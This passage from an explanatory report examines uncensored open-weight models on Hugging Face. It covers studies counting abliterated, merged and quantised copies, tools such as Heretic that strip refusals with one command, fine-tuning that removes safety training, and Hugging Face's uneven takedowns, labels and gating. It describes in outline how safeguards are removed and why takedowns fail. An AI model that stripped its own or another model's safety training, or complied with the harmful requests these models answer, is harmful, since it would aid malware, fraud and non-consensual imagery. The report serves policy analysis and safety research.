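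The leaderboard's average couldn't replace a safety test. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, its average score on GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU rose from 71.7 to 73.0, while its harmful answers on DirectHarm more than doubled. The less safe model would have ranked higher on the average of those three tests.

Hu's results allow a closer comparison, because Hu used five of the six tests from the leaderboard's second version. On those five, the Gemma chat model averages 53.9 and the merge with 10% of the base averages 53.6, before any adjustment for guessing. The 0.3-point gap is smaller than the random variation in a typical score. Anyone choosing parent models by these averages would have seen almost no difference between the two, even though the merge scored 28 points lower on ToxiGen.

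## What circulates now and what platforms remove

Merges make up only a small part of the uncensored models now on the Hub. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 12,360 repositories (Hub pages for publishing a model or dataset) connected with removing safety training. Only 547 of them, or 4.4%, held merges, while two-thirds held repackaged copies of models that were already uncensored. The study, by the company 10a Labs, covers repositories published from January 2024 to early March 2026.

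### How 10a Labs made the count

The researchers searched the Hub for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copy | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Dataset for removing safety training | 178 |
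| Irrelevant result | 5,367 |

Nobody checked a sample of these decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers also counted repositories rather than distinct models, so the same weights uploaded under two names count twice. The audit of uncensored Gemma models had found four groups of such duplicates.

The method probably undercounts merges. A search for terms that advertise missing refusals won't find a merge whose author never mentioned the change or never noticed it. The count also starts after December 2023, when merges such as trinity-v1 led the 7B ranking, so it can't show how much merging added to the supply in its first months. But it is evidence against the idea that merging drives the supply today. Even if the search had missed two merges for every one it found, merges would be only about one repository in eight.

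### Two earlier counts

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models by tracing their parent models and training datasets. The card for one model, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, doesn't mention refusals but names a training dataset known to contain harmful answers. The researchers linked 17,104 models to their parents and datasets, labelled some from their descriptions, and trained a program to infer the labels of the rest. The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored.

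| | Garcia and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| Total | 12,360 | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 (66%) | 8,647 (75%) |
| Merges | 547 (4%) | 744 (6%) |
| Merges as a share of models that aren't copies | 14% | 25% |

The last row could mean that merging became relatively less common as easier methods spread. But part of the difference probably comes from the search method, because tracing models' parents finds merges that keyword searches miss.

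Lin and colleagues also used a wider definition of "uncensored" that includes models with no safety training to remove. Their most downloaded example, Mistral 7B, has almost 20 million downloads and is the base model behind most of the leading merges. Hugging Face's Zephyr is on the list too. The total is therefore too high to use as a measure of how many people deliberately removed refusals.

In a third count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories by keyword. One of the keywords was "roleplay", so some of the creators may only have wanted a model for telling stories. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as models several times their size.

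### Merges mostly inherit their compliance

Lin and colleagues compared a sample of uncensored models with the models they were made from. They took 12 models made by each of four methods, sent each one 55 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases. This measure is generous because it also counts rambling or useless answers as compliance.

| Method | Parent models complied | Resulting models complied |
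|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Abliteration edits a model's weights to stop it from refusing. It builds on 2024 research by Arditi and his colleagues, who found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. Both fine-tuning and abliteration turned models that usually refused into models that usually complied. Merging did not have this effect, because the parent models already complied with most requests.

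One of the tested merges, Konstanta-7B, combined a deliberately "evil" model that complied with 85% of the requests and an ordinary merge that complied with 47%. Konstanta complied with 58%, a little below the midpoint, though with only 55 requests that gap could be due to chance. This result fits the experiments in which a merge's refusals depended on how strongly each parent had learned to refuse or comply.

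So someone else usually has to remove a model's refusals before a hobbyist can merge it. Merging then spreads the resulting compliance and combines it with other skills. The hobbyists' tools were used here too. Mergekit was named in 538 of the 744 merges, and SLERP was the most common method.

A small number of merges can still have many users. Lin and colleagues found MythoMax, Gryphe's 2023 role-play merge, behind more commercial websites than any other uncensored model. It powered 18 of the 52 web applications they could trace to uncensored open models, most of them for erotic role-play. MythoMax appeared before January 2024, so the 10a Labs count excludes it. Licences did little to restrain these businesses, since a quarter of the 98 models they used didn't permit commercial use.

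### Removing refusals with one command

Abliteration used to require some knowledge of how a model works internally. In November 2025, Weidmann's program Heretic reduced it to one command. Garcia and colleagues found no models made with Heretic in October and 132 in November, more than half of the original uncensored models published that month. Before Heretic's release, people had published about 89 such models a month. Over the following four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers in the study grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

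Heretic was probably not the only cause. It accounted for about 54% of the new models in early 2026. People apparently made the other 155 or so a month by other means, and that is well above the earlier rate. Some of those may also be Heretic models, since about a fifth of all originals came with no indication of how they were made. New base models could have contributed too. Chinese models were the base for about 1% of modified models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mainly because people were modifying Alibaba's Qwen.

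A hobbyist with Heretic has little reason to remove refusals by merging, because Heretic needs only the model they want to change. Merging requires at least two compatible models, one of them already uncensored, and it may weaken the result.

### Why deleting a model leaves its copies

Most people can't run a model in the form its author publishes. A 7B model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up about 15 GB. Quantisation rounds the weights to use fewer bits each, and at 4 bits the same model takes up about 4 GB, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Volunteers quantise other people's models and upload the smaller files under their own accounts. Those files don't depend on the original repository, so they remain available if Hugging Face deletes it.

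Garcia and colleagues found 2.4 copies for every original and concluded that removing originals doesn't meaningfully reduce availability. But the number of copies per original varies a lot. The account huihui-ai had 192 originals, from which other people had made about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that account, the overall average falls to about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those would make it harder to get.

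It is also unclear how much people rely on the copies. Garcia and colleagues argue that a model is not practically available at scale to application developers until someone compresses it. But Sokhansanj found that uncompressed models were the most downloaded, even though more than half of the repositories used a format designed for consumer hardware. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who rents a new machine every day may download the same file each time.

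A few accounts make most of the copies:

| Account | Copies | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% |

Together the three account for 52%. They may not be three separate operations, since RichardErkhov claims to be part of "Team mradermacher". That team takes public requests for compressed versions of new models and has about 3,000 discussion threads.

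This concentration gives Hugging Face somewhere to act. Stopping mradermacher from publishing uncensored models would affect more of the supply than deleting hundreds of originals whose makers published only one each. Deleting whole accounts would be a blunt way to do it, because some of these volunteers compress almost anything. RichardErkhov has more than 26,000 models, and the 364 in the study are about 1.4% of them. (The study itself puts the share at 6%, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

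The Triangle104 account shows what a large removal might look like. Its owner chose models to copy whose names or descriptions suggested that they were uncensored. After the researchers collected their data, the account's profile and all its models disappeared from the Hub. The researchers don't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner closed it. They present the case as evidence that copies survive a takedown, but the account's own copies are gone from the Hub, and they don't report how many of the same models remain available from others.

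Copies on other sites are harder to remove. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has its own library, which Hugging Face does not control.

### What people build with them

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. Hartford's Dolphin series accounted for 499 of them, or 30%. The researchers attribute this mainly to Ollama, which lets a programmer install Dolphin with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

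Convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. Programmers were publishing about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. Most of the projects were obscure. Together, the projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an average of seven each.

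The study classes 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classes all the others as "ambiguous" and has no harmless category, so even an application for summarising documents at home would count as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller malicious share when two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand. The reviewers judged that most had benign purposes and classed 14, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling.

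The samples differ in date and size, so some of the gap may be real. Garcia and colleagues describe one programmer who built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a version of Dolphin. The programmer didn't modify the model but supplied the criminal purpose through instructions and the surrounding software, so nobody could have discovered that purpose from the model's page on the Hub alone.

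Companies also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Volunteers then made 73 copies of it, and 77 projects on GitHub use either that model or Venice.ai's service. A rule aimed only at hobbyists or only at companies would miss part of this activity.

### The Hub's content policy

Hugging Face revised its content policy in June 2023, a month after the leaderboard opened. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent its core value, covering both what users see and how people's identities appear. It preferred that users and authors settle conflicts in public discussion, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

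The principle of consent is useful against fake nudes, because the people pictured never agreed to them, but it is less useful against scam messages, because the model doesn't depict the victims.

The current policy is more specific. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, an archived excerpt, it prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. It also prohibits sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, before uploading anything, users must reduce the risk that people could use it to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this requirement under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere.

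None of these clauses lists removing safety training as an offence. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation in itself, but the wording doesn't clearly support that reading. A model that answers every question will answer questions about malware, yet its maker may have designed it for fiction. Stokel-Walker describes the same difficulty in applying a ban that depends on a model's purpose, since removing the safeguards doesn't establish what that purpose is.

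The company can act without deciding whether uncensored models fall within the listed categories, because another clause lets it moderate material outside them case by case. It can therefore remove these models but is not required to.

### Warning labels and gated access

Hugging Face also has measures milder than removal. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it argued against treating openness as all or nothing and called for more ways to control how people share and reuse models.

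One of these is the "not for all audiences" label, which an author adds to a model's metadata. Visitors then have to click through a warning to read the model card. Like the merge tag, the label depends largely on authors to add it, though staff sometimes ask them to. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, giadap pointed an author to the content policy and proposed the label because the material was explicit. lunarflu made a similar request on another page, in *Add tag "not-for-all-audiences" (NSFW)*.

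Lin and colleagues found the label on 1,916 of their uncensored models, or 16.5%, and took this to mean that Hugging Face had identified those models as violating its policy. But model authors can add the label themselves, and anyone can still download a labeled model. The label may also be more closely tied to erotic content than to whether a model refuses requests. A model that would explain how to write ransomware but had no sexual theme might never get one.

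The other measure is gated access, which makes users accept an author's conditions before downloading the files. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, users get access automatically unless the author chooses to approve requests manually. Gating therefore screens nobody by default, although it may deter people who don't want to give their name. Sokhansanj notes that anyone who republishes a gated model can drop the login requirement, so users can get the same weights without the original host knowing.

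### What Hugging Face removed and what it left

After the complaints about GPT-4chan in 2022, Hugging Face eventually blocked downloads, but people who already had the model could keep their copies.

The company hasn't always treated similar models alike. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. A co-founder who removed one of them cited the ban on impersonation without consent and a rule in the underlying software's licence against political uses. Models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

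In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of the powerful Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". According to Stokel-Walker, its maker, Audnai, still had another abliterated version on the Hub in November, behind a page of conditions. Audnai advertised that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account offered a version of GLM-5.3 that it described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

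Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. If the name was the reason, makers could avoid removal by choosing a less conspicuous one. This would repeat a problem from the leaderboard, where authors who disclosed contaminated ancestors were the easiest to flag. But the model still on the Hub with an openly offensive description doesn't fit that explanation, and the company may not have got round to removing it.

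These models are far more capable than the 7B merges of 2023. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Known vulnerabilities are less dangerous than undiscovered ones because browser makers can fix them, but many people are slow to install updates. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions.

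Hugging Face had an easier decision when a model could harm the person who downloaded it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported on a scan of all 3.27 million public models that found five with hidden malicious code, including two "uncensored" models uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available on Ollama.

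A scanner can find a Windows program hidden in a weights file, and no honest user wants one there. A hidden trojan also harms the Hub's users, so they have the same reason to report it that they had for reporting inflated scores.

These cases are a poor sample of Hugging Face's decisions because they are the ones journalists and researchers noticed, and the company may remove other models without anyone writing about it. According to Stokel-Walker, more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" were on the site in July 2026, so the company evidently doesn't remove models for those words alone.

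### Pressure from payment companies and the press

In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that depict real people because of pressure from payment processors. The ban led users to move more than 5,000 of these models to the Hub, according to 404 Media.

Payment companies got Civitai to remove material after years of criticism had failed to, but much of it moved elsewhere. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still on the Hugging Face Hub more than a week after 404 Media's report. At least one was designed to create sexual content with the likeness of an actress who looked like a teenager.

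Press coverage had some effect. By June 2026, Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from most of the accounts that Transformer had identified, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Most of the accounts remained, and the site still hosted many similar tools. The company had apparently dealt with the examples in the articles without looking very hard for others.

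### The EU's ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. According to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and those without reasonable safeguards against it. It applies to the companies that develop the systems and to people who use them to make such images.

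Bouchaud and Semenzin investigated Hugging Face for the non-profit AI Forensics before the ban took effect. They focused on Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. They had an AI model read the code of the most popular Spaces for generating images and video, up to 100 for each type of task. About 3% of these Spaces checked the results for explicit content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The researchers then asked nine leading image-editing models to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did.

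To find out what people wanted, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high, because a user who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts separately. The results still show that many people came to a general-purpose site with requests of this kind.

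*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) presents the investigation as an argument that the ban will miss its target, because the tools are hosted on Hugging Face and don't have to be apps. But Bouchaud and Semenzin called the ban a step forward. A Space that undresses people on request and has no safeguards looks much like the systems the ban describes. It is less clear how the ban would apply to weights that someone downloads and runs at home.

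The ban does not cover language models that write scam messages or malware. Other EU rules on general-purpose models depend partly on how much computing a developer has used, and people in this community would seldom reach such a threshold. Merging involves no training, and fine-tuning away a model's refusals can take very little computing. In one experiment that Sokhansanj cites, about an hour of fine-tuning on a consumer graphics card with 100 examples made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

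### A new owner for the Hub

In 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker argued that the purchase made the platform's handling of uncensored models more of an issue. The existing policy would let a new owner remove many more of them, starting with the few accounts that make most of the copies. But Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the Hub open, since people who run models on their own computers often buy its graphics cards.
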